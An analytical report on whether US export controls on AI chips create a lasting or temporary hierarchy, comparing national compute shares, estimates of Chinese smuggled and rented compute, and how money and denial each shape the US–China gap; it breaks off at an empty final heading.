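# Whether Denying Countries Compute Creates a Lasting or a Temporary AI Hierarchy

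## What would make an AI hierarchy durable?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and to test ideas for better ones. It consists mainly of specialised chips in large data centres, and a few countries have most of it. Since October 2022 the United States has practised compute denial, the use of government measures to stop a country from buying, renting or making advanced AI chips. Its main target is China, though the rules now affect many other countries.

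Concentration and denial together produce a hierarchy. Some countries can build and run the most capable models, others can run what foreign companies sell or rent to them, and some can do little of either. Officials and researchers disagree about how long this hierarchy could last. Some expect that an early lead in compute will help the leader extend it until nobody can catch up. Others expect a delay of a few years, after which the denied country makes its own chips or learns to manage with fewer. How long the hierarchy lasts depends a good deal on what counts as being behind, which depends on what compute is used for.

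### What the chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. Running the model, or inference, combines the same numbers with a user's input to produce an answer. Training and inference both repeat a few arithmetic operations an enormous number of times, and an AI chip performs many of them at once.

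Chips differ in processing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated processing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. With 1 million H100e, a company could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

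Training compute is used to build a model, and inference compute is used to run it. The need for inference compute grows with each user and task. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas on small models, generate synthetic data and train models that are never released. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between inference and R&D, which covers both training and experiments.

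The training runs that produce released models account for a small share of developers' spending on research and development compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

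This matters for a country short of chips because most of the leader's spending goes to finding out what works. A follower that learns the answer from publications, rumours or the leader's own products can skip part of the search. If followers do this on a large scale, they should devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu draw no conclusion because they have data on only three companies.

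### Why chips are easier to withhold than ideas

Policy writers often describe the inputs to AI as a triad of data, algorithms and compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the label to Ben Buchanan, who argued that compute gave the United States a uniquely durable advantage over its rivals. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

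A chip is a physical object that only one user can use at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off everyone else's access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that officials can count chips and measure their speed, and that large installations are hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The last reason is the small number of suppliers. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines, which cost over $100 million each. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first such machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure.

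Most AI developers rent their chips over a network, so a chip's location does not determine who uses it. This weakens export controls, because for several years a Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could still rent them in a third country.

### What the United States restricts

The rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI, and of the equipment and software for making them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that the Commerce Department widened the definition of a restricted chip in 2023, after Nvidia had designed versions that fell just below the first limits. In 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip's processor with data fast enough to keep it running. The government has also loosened the controls. The Congressional Research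 Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines President Trump's decision, announced in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, extended the controls to rented compute. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. A law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", a rating that multiplies a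 chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a very small installation by the standards of the largest developers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

### Rank, ratio, lag and use

Durability is how long a difference between two countries lasts, so it depends on which difference is meant. The leader here is the country with more compute, and the follower is the country with less. Rank order is only which country is ahead. The ratio gap is the leader's amount of whatever is being compared, divided by the follower's. The lag is the time the follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached.

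These measures can behave quite differently. Suppose the leader has 2 million H100e and the follower 1 million, and both stocks grow 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI computing capacity according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. After about nine months, the leader has 4 million and the follower 2 million. As long as this growth continues, the leader stays in first place with twice the follower's stock, and the follower stays nine months behind. But the difference in the number of chips doubles every nine months, so a chart of the two totals would seem to show the follower falling further and further behind.

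The growth rate does much of the work here, as a few more cases make plain.

| Yearly growth in both countries | Lag at a ratio gap of 2 | Lag at a ratio gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | about 7 years | about 20 years |
| 2.6-fold | about 9 months | about 2 years |
| 10-fold | about 4 months | about 10 months |

No stock of chips can grow 2.6-fold a year for decades. If growth slowed to 10% a year and the follower's compute stayed the same fraction of the leader's, a lag of two years would stretch to twenty. For the lag to stay at a few months through such a slowdown, the follower would have to nearly match the leader's compute, and even then the ranking could stay the same. A fixed ranking is therefore weak evidence of a large advantage. These are lags in compute, and the lag in what models can do also depends on how quickly methods improve and spread.

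It is also unclear which quantity of compute to compare. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas argues that national totals are misleading because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the best American training runs. On that view, a country could have far less compute in total and still build a frontier model, one as capable as the best at the time. The argument is strongest for training, because concentrating a country's chips in one laboratory leaves fewer for everyone else's experiments and for serving users.

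A fourth measure is how widely a country uses AI. A country with the best model might use it little, while another uses a slightly older one throughout its factories and hospitals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the productivity gains go to whoever puts models to use quickly, and that smaller models built for particular jobs can provide much of the value. China's government has made wide use a policy through its "AI Plus" initiative to build AI into manufacturing, health care, education and public services.

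A shortage of chips also limits how widely a country can use AI, since every answer uses inference compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had to restrict access for paying software developers after it released its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it could not meet demand. Yet AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused at the time, many of them in badly run centres owned by state firms. Denying a country chips directly affects how much compute it owns, but not how well it uses that compute.

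### Three positions in the hierarchy

The United States leads in AI and also writes the export rules, with help from allies whose companies control parts of the supply chain. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment soon after the United States introduced similar controls in October 2022. American leadership therefore depends partly on other governments' continued cooperation.

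China, the follower being denied compute, has large technology companies, its own chip industry, and developers whose models come close to the American ones. Brookings, another Washington research institute, puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind. It attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls, so denial cannot account for the whole gap.

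Most other countries are allowed to buy or rent advanced chips but own few. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, also own very little of the hardware they use, but they rent mostly from companies under the same government. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a country whose hospitals and ministries run on foreign-owned data centres is exposed to price rises, espionage and political pressure. Gupta and Reddie go further, arguing that American controls push poorer countries into dependence on software and infrastructure from richer ones.

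Permission to buy chips can also be revoked. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let 18 partner countries buy freely and capped compute for most of the rest. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. The November 2026 rule formally removed it but added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there might pass them on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the government receives the required reports. Countries in this middle position can often rent the best models on the day of release, so a durable hierarchy might consist less in their lagging behind those models than in their never controlling the terms of access.

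### A lead that compounds, or a delay

Those who expect the hierarchy to last argue that an advantage in compute reinforces itself. More compute allows more experiments, which yield better methods. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys more chips. If AI systems take over part of the research, chips will begin to replace researchers as well, and the country with the most chips will in effect have the largest research staff. Money is important to this cycle because the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months up to 2023, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by spending more. Harithas reports that some strategic planners expect the first country to reach human-level general AI to found a "hundred-year dynasty".

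The claim that denying compute creates a lasting hierarchy has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the lead would survive the end of denial because the leader would by then be improving faster than anyone else could. In the weak version, the lead lasts only as long as governments keep defending it. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it competes with Chinese developers, describes two scenarios for 2028 that fit the weak version. In one, the US government tightens the controls and the American advantage holds. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese companies catch up with American ones and even overtake them.

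The opposing view is that denial only buys time. Chatham House gives the main reasons: smugglers get around the rules, and developers find ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Gupta and Reddie point to DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, strong models that Chinese companies trained on chips the rules still allowed. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to become widely available less than a year after they appear. Denial may also lead countries to make their own chips sooner. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have clearly accelerated Beijing's long-standing effort to do so.

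Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Chinese models could stay only months behind for years while the ratio gap in compute widens, so evidence of a short lag does not refute the claim that the compute gap is growing. There is also disagreement about whether denial will matter more or less over time. If followers adapt, it should matter less. Harithas expects it to matter more, arguing that China can piece together enough chips for today's largest training runs but will not be able to once a single model needs millions of them. So far, China has adapted better in models than in hardware. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that the controls had seriously held back Chinese chipmaking without seriously slowing the improvement of Chinese models, and thought it uncertain whether either effect would last.

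Even a short delay could have lasting results if something irreversible happened during it, such as one country gaining a decisive military advantage or AI research no longer needing people. Brookings observed, in an article defending looser controls, that the objections to selling China better chips depend on how near superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is. It judged that progress had plateaued, which events have since contradicted. Its point about timing still holds, because a two-year lag that is only a commercial nuisance if AI improves slowly could decide the contest if AI improves quickly.

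## How unequally is AI compute divided among countries?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China and about four times as much as all the remaining countries combined. These ratios come from a count of AI chips that Epoch AI released in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

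The count relies mainly on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, explains that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips there. Most chips therefore cross at least one border on the way to a data centre and appear in trade statistics. Epoch AI added production data for chips that stay in the country where they are made.

Six months earlier, Epoch AI had used a different method and estimated about half that share for China. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle each owned. Google alone had about 25%. Epoch AI converts the revenue that chip companies report into numbers of chips, then assigns the chips to buyers. According to its *Methodology*, Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 sales are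 easy to assign because Nvidia made those models for the Chinese market. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad.

Sources disagree mostly about China's share of AI compute. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the American share at roughly 75%, close to the customs figure.

### Location, ownership and use

Suppose Oracle, an American company, owns chips in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Those chips would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. The customs data measure location, and the April data measure ownership. Epoch AI warns that the April data do not show who uses the chips.

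*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to count compute by use. It adds up every way Chinese companies get compute, for a total of about 2.8 million H100e. Adding its categories one at a time, and comparing each total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e worldwide, shows how much China's share depends on what is counted.

| What the count includes | Running total (H100e) | Share of world total |
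|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | about 1.2 million | 6% |
| plus chips from other Chinese makers | about 1.4 million | 7% |
| plus smuggled chips | about 1.8 million | 9% |
| plus chips rented abroad | about 2.8 million | 14% |

The first row covers nearly the same chips as Epoch AI's ownership count, and the results agree. The third row is close to the customs figure, as expected if customs records include many of the smuggled chips. Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China.

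Rented compute is the least certain part of China's total because cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimates it at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, and China's total at 1.8 million to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute. A colleague working separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and got nearly the same central figure. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but two estimates with such wide margins could also agree by luck.

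ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right that delay matters less, since the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data centre. Rented compute should therefore count for training as well as inference. It is also the part of these companies' compute most exposed to the American licence rule of November 2026.

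### Chips, operations and electricity

CSIS gives a much smaller gap. It projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (AI chips of all kinds) and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The gap is smaller mainly because CSIS counts chips without adjusting for how powerful they are. CSIS notes that the gap in computing power is larger, because American chips are better. A generous definition of Chinese compute can't explain the difference, since the projection leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

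Chip counts can overstate a country's computing power. The H20, for example, has about 15% of an H100's rated processing power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). 何 reports that, in Epoch AI's customs data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power.

CSIS and ChinaTalk also disagree about the number of chips. CSIS expected China to receive 1.9 million H20s and related B20s by the end of 2025, but H20 sales stopped that April. CSIS puts the number of A800s and H800s, which the United States restricted in 2023, at 790,000, while ChinaTalk puts it at fewer than 240,000.

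Converting chips into H100e adjusts for processing power but introduces other errors. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which real programs rarely reach, often because the chip is waiting for data from memory. The H20 has unusually fast memory for its processing power, and ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100 at running models, so H100e understates its capacity for inference. H100e probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

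The choice of unit may matter more as chips change. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated processing power grew 2.6-fold. The agent-capacity measure, the newer of the two, accounts for memory and communication between chips. If the newest chips have improved most in these areas, a country that cannot buy them is falling further behind in inference than the H100e figures suggest.

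An estimate of a country's compute can double depending on the number format it assumes. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). That is about 800,000 H100 equivalents if the official meant 8-bit operations, and about 1.6 million if the official meant 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast.

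Some analysts measure electricity instead, in gigawatts (GW). This is useful to governments planning power grids, but it overstates China's share of computing power because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts China's current share at 11.5% in gigawatts and around 5% in H100e, both from Epoch AI's ownership data. The 11.5% is close to the customs count's 10% only by coincidence, since the customs count measures processing power.

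### The largest single sites

CSIS argues that what matters is whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips. If so, the largest data centres are a better guide than national totals. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has 81,000 H100e in operation. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

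Huawei does not publish the number of chips at the campus, so this estimate relies on satellite images. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power the equipment inside can use. The estimate excludes one of the campus's three zones, which had too few cooling towers for AI chips. At the other buildings, signs of activity such as water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours where fans were turning suggested that three were running. The estimate assumes that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier, which gives 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

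This estimate involves a lot of guesswork, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese AI sites and found only two that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 104,000 H100e when a fourth building opens around the end of 2026, and 141,000 in early 2028. It also gives the site's present power capacity as 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling for an actual H100 in a large cluster.

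CSIS thought China could match American training runs that used about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. Huawei has put more than 100,000 of its own chips on one campus at Horinger, which partly supports this. But the largest American site has grown to more than a million H100e. The largest known American site has about 14 times the compute of the largest known Chinese site, twice the ratio between the national totals, so China does not seem to have made up for its smaller stock by concentrating it. It could still do so by linking several sites, renting compute abroad or building undetected sites, and CSIS expects it to hide its largest clusters.

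### The rest of the world

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe produces about 25% of the world's economic output but has about 5% of its AI compute, down from the 6% or 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Most of Europe's capacity is in the Nordic countries, and the region's total should reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026.

The large capacity figures for the Gulf and India are still only announced plans. Europe 2031 lists 5 GW for the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 GW for Saudi Arabia and 5 GW for India, along with big projects in South Korea, Canada and Brazil. If it goes ahead, the Emirati plan alone would equal about a sixth of the world's AI data centre capacity at the start of 2026, which was about 30 GW. These figures also count capacity by location, so a Gulf data centre owned by an American company adds to the host country's share, even though the American government has a good deal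 of influence over it.

Well over a hundred other countries have shares so small that the main counts do not list them. Epoch AI's ownership data put most buyers outside the United States and China in a single "Other" category, along with smaller American companies. One percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100e. A country with 760 H100s, roughly the threshold for the new American rule on rented compute, would have had about 0.004%. The United States has tens of thousands of times as much compute as such a country, and the choice of counting method hardly matters.

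### How the shares are changing

The gap has been widening. According to 何, the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. Because the world's stock grows so fast, recent purchases soon outweigh older ones. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the United States keeps taking 78% of the additions, its overall share will reach about 76% within a year. Ownership data show the same trend. Epoch AI finds that the combined share of the world's AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, and that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen.

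*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count, attributed about 75% of the performance of the supercomputers in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China. The customs count covers chips in general, so the apparent fall in China's share from 15% to 10% is weak evidence of a steep decline and may only reflect the change of method. China's share could also fall while its compute grew rapidly. If its share fell from 6% to 5% in a year when the world's compute grew 2.6-fold, China would still have more than doubled its stock.

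Europe 2031 forecasts that the American share of AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will fall slightly to just under 70% by 2031. China would have 15%, Europe slightly over 5% and everyone else about 11%. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had forecast 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031 starts from that figure but lowers it to about 370 GW by 2031, assuming that a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines will slow yearly growth from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold.

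The regional shares are less well supported than the total. The Chinese figure comes from AI Futures Project work that was still unpublished, and the American figure is the remainder after subtracting all the others. The European figure assumes that companies will build most of the data centres they have announced. For the rest of the world, 11% would be about 41 GW, but the very large projects that Europe 2031 lists total only 24 GW. A rise in China's share also requires many more chips than its industry makes now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Chinese chips remain as inefficient as they are today, 15% of the gigawatts would provide only about 7% of the processing power.

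Even Europe 2031's forecast, which is favourable to China, implies that China would fall more years behind the United States. China would have about 55 GW in 2031, a level the United States would pass in 2027 if its share stayed at about 70%. That would put China four or five years behind in installed capacity, compared with about two years at the start of 2026. The lag grows because expansion slows, even though the ratio of US to Chinese capacity falls from about six to one to less than five to one.

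Europe 2031 also describes a scenario in which a more ambitious Europe reaches 15% of AI compute by 2031. Because it expects chip factories to run near full capacity whatever happens, most of Europe's gain would come from the American share, which would be about nine percentage points lower.

None of these projections puts China ahead by 2031. But in a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a contributor to the *AI 2027* compute forecast saw a serious chance that China would overtake the United States in compute after 2030. The contributor argued that by then China might have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, while American companies would be running short of electricity. China already has plenty of electricity, as Cottier and Bye note, so the argument depends mainly on whether it will have the machines.

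## How much of the gap comes from denial and how much from money?

European companies can buy almost any AI chip on the market, yet Europe has only about half as much AI compute as China, which has faced American export controls since 2022. So a region can be short of compute without being denied chips, and part of China's shortage may have the same causes as Europe's.

Money is the most obvious cause of the gap. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A country would need over $7 billion to invest 1% as much this year, and more in 2027, when the companies plan to increase their spending.

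The Gulf states can pay for and power gigawatts of data centres, but their own companies could probably use only a small part of that capacity, so the plans depend on foreign tenants. European companies want AI, but they rent much of it from American cloud providers, which can spend the profits on chips outside Europe. Electricity matters too, which helps explain why most of Europe's capacity is in the Nordic countries, where power is plentiful.

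### What China would buy without controls

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would buy if the controls disappeared. McGuire, of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* against President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own industry could make until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so this would also exceed the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies have in all, including smuggled and rented chips. The calculation shows how little China can make, but the three million is an assumption, equal to about 9% of McGuire's forecast for Nvidia's output that year, rather than an estimate of how many chips China would order or could afford.

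Nvidia's sales before the controls are a better guide to demand. McGuire notes that China then provided 20–25% of the company's revenue. If China had that share of the world's AI compute today, instead of 10%, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion, the United States would have about two and a half to three times as much as China, not seven times. This estimate may overstate the effect of denial, because much of Nvidia's revenue then came from chips for video games, and American companies had not yet begun their enormous purchases of AI chips.

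When McGuire wrote, American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, the same as the ratio in compute. McGuire concludes that Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get the chips, though the matching ratios could also mean that money explains the whole gap. If McGuire is right, Chinese spending should have stayed low as long as the controls lasted, and Goldman Sachs did expect it to stagnate until 2027.

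It rose sharply instead. The table gives capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, from the companies' results.

| Company | Capital spending | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Tencent | $12.2 billion | +527% |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | +60% |

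The American figures come from Fitzgerald and from Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, and the Chinese ones from Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Alibaba and Tencent's combined spending nearly tripled in a year, while that of the four American companies rose by 84%. China still could not freely buy the best chips, so lack of access to them cannot have limited spending as much as McGuire thought.

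These totals cover more than AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion. Tencent's includes land, offices and intellectual property, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Tencent's sixfold rise also starts from a weak quarter in 2025, when its spending fell 24%, according to KrASIA, and includes large advance payments. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* quotes the company as calling recent payments abnormally high. *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026) reports that Alibaba blamed some of its increase on more expensive chip components, and money spent on higher prices adds no compute. ByteDance, probably one of China's largest buyers, is privately owned and missing from the table.

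The Chinese companies are also much smaller. Lim calculates in *Alibaba's cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill* that Alibaba and Tencent each invested about a quarter of their revenue in the June quarter. In the September quarter, they invested about 28% of their combined revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested about 41%. If Alibaba and Tencent matched that percentage, and China's compute rose in proportion, the American lead would shrink from seven times to a little under five.

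So without controls, the United States might have between two and a half and five times China's compute. Both ends of that range are rough estimates. The lower half seems more likely, because Chinese companies would get better chips for their money and could have earned more from AI since 2022.

The budgets of smaller developers also suggest that money matters a good deal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad at the time, so legal access alone was evidently not enough to bring these two near Anthropic's level of spending.

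The November 2026 rule on rented compute is a cleaner test of denial, because it changed access to chips within days and did not directly change anyone's finances. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company would need longer to train its next Hunyuan model, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". But Tencent expected no effect on its cloud business, which mostly runs existing models and can do so on Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicted that cloud revenue would grow 30–45% next year. It had just grown 53%, so if that pace would otherwise have continued, the new rules and uncertain supplies will cost Alibaba about 5–15% of its cloud revenue in the first year. Executives have reasons to reassure investors, so the damage could be greater. These forecasts also reflect the effect of adding one rule to four years of earlier ones, not the effect of all the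 rules together.

Denial can also reduce investment, so part of what looks like a shortage of money is an effect of denial. In September Alibaba announced a goal of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, as China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026) reported. After the rule came out, Wu said Alibaba might lower both the goal and its capital spending, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*.

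### How compute pays for more compute

Money and denial are also hard to separate because each year's compute helps pay for the next year's. Alibaba's accounts, described in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), illustrate this.

1. Alibaba buys chips and builds data centres. It invested 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026.
2. It rents computing power to other companies and uses some itself, to train and run its Qwen models. Its cloud business brought in 61 billion yuan and an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion.
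3. That profit covers only about a sixth of the investment, so the rest has to come from Alibaba's other businesses, its savings and investors. In August Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI.
4. Investors put up the money because they expect future revenue. Wu has told them that spending on AI compute should pay for itself within three years.
5. Alibaba buys more chips, which let it serve more customers.

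The American version of this loop is far larger. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. It also finds that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Such figures depend on accounting choices. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure for OpenAI was $20 billion higher than the company's usual measure because it counted sales through partners in full.

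A shortage of chips could explain some of the difference in revenue, since a company that cannot serve more customers cannot charge them. Alibaba said in November 2025 that demand for AI was growing faster than it could install servers (Sun, 2025). But Fortune (2026) also describes tighter capital and a smaller pool of profits in China's home market. More chips alone would not persuade Chinese customers to pay American prices. Chinese developers were weak even in applications, which need much less compute than frontier training. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) counted only four Chinese companies among the 100 private firms whose AI apps earned the most recurring revenue.

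American investment also depends heavily on expectations. Over the past year Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left from their operations after capital investment. That was 70% less than the year before, and in the latest quarter only Microsoft's was positive. Google has still committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

### A lead that needs buying again

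This loop gives the leader an advantage in buying new chips, but chips already bought lose importance quickly because the stock grows so fast. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a country that starts with one million chips and retires none has 2.6 million a year later, and 62% of them are less than a year old. In general, if the stock grows *g*-fold in a year, that share is 1 − 1/*g*.

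A follower that had the money and could find sellers could therefore close most of the gap quickly. A leader that starts with seven million chips and triples its stock in a year buys 14 million more. If a follower that starts with one million also buys 14 million, it ends the year with 15 million to the leader's 21 million, and the leader's advantage falls from seven times to 1.4 times. The effect is much weaker when stocks grow slowly.

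| Yearly growth in the leader's stock | Share of its chips less than a year old | Ratio gap after one year of equal purchases, starting from 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 9% | 4.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 2.3 |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 1.5 |
| 3-fold | 67% | 1.4 |

No follower is about to buy as much as the United States, but the calculation shows that the lead depends on buying more every year. Paying customers, investors' confidence, and contracts with suppliers make this possible, and they last longer than the chips do. The same arithmetic applies to denial, because it limits purchases of new chips. While stocks grow this fast, controls can open a large gap within a few years, and lifting them could close much of it just as fast if the follower had enough money. This fits the weak version of the claim about a lasting hierarchy, in which the lead survives only as long as governments defend it.

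Chips also become obsolete. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its recent investment in technical infrastructure, to remain useful for six years. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 300 times larger in six years, and today's chips would make up at most 0.3% of it. Wear matters more if growth stops. A leader that bought nothing for six years would then have to replace nearly all its servers. Alphabet expects its data centres to last between seven and 40 years, so a lead in sites and buildings lasts longer than a lead in chips.

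### If investment falls

The main danger to the American loop is that investors lose patience. After Alphabet published its third-quarter results, its shares fell almost 13%, the worst trading day in the company's history. Slowing growth in its search business was one reason, so the fall can't be attributed to AI spending alone. Amazon's free cash flow went from positive $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year. But Microsoft told investors that it still could not meet demand, and when it cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, it blamed late deliveries from other companies.

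A slump would narrow the gap only if American companies cut back more than Chinese ones. If both countries halved their purchases, the ratio between them would stay the same. Slower growth would also lengthen the lag. Chinese companies depend on investors' patience too. Alibaba does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of 2028.

Countries in the middle of the hierarchy might gain more from an American slump, if suppliers with unsold chips offered them better prices and earlier delivery. China would benefit less, because the controls would still restrict its companies' access to the cheaper chips.

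### State money and electricity

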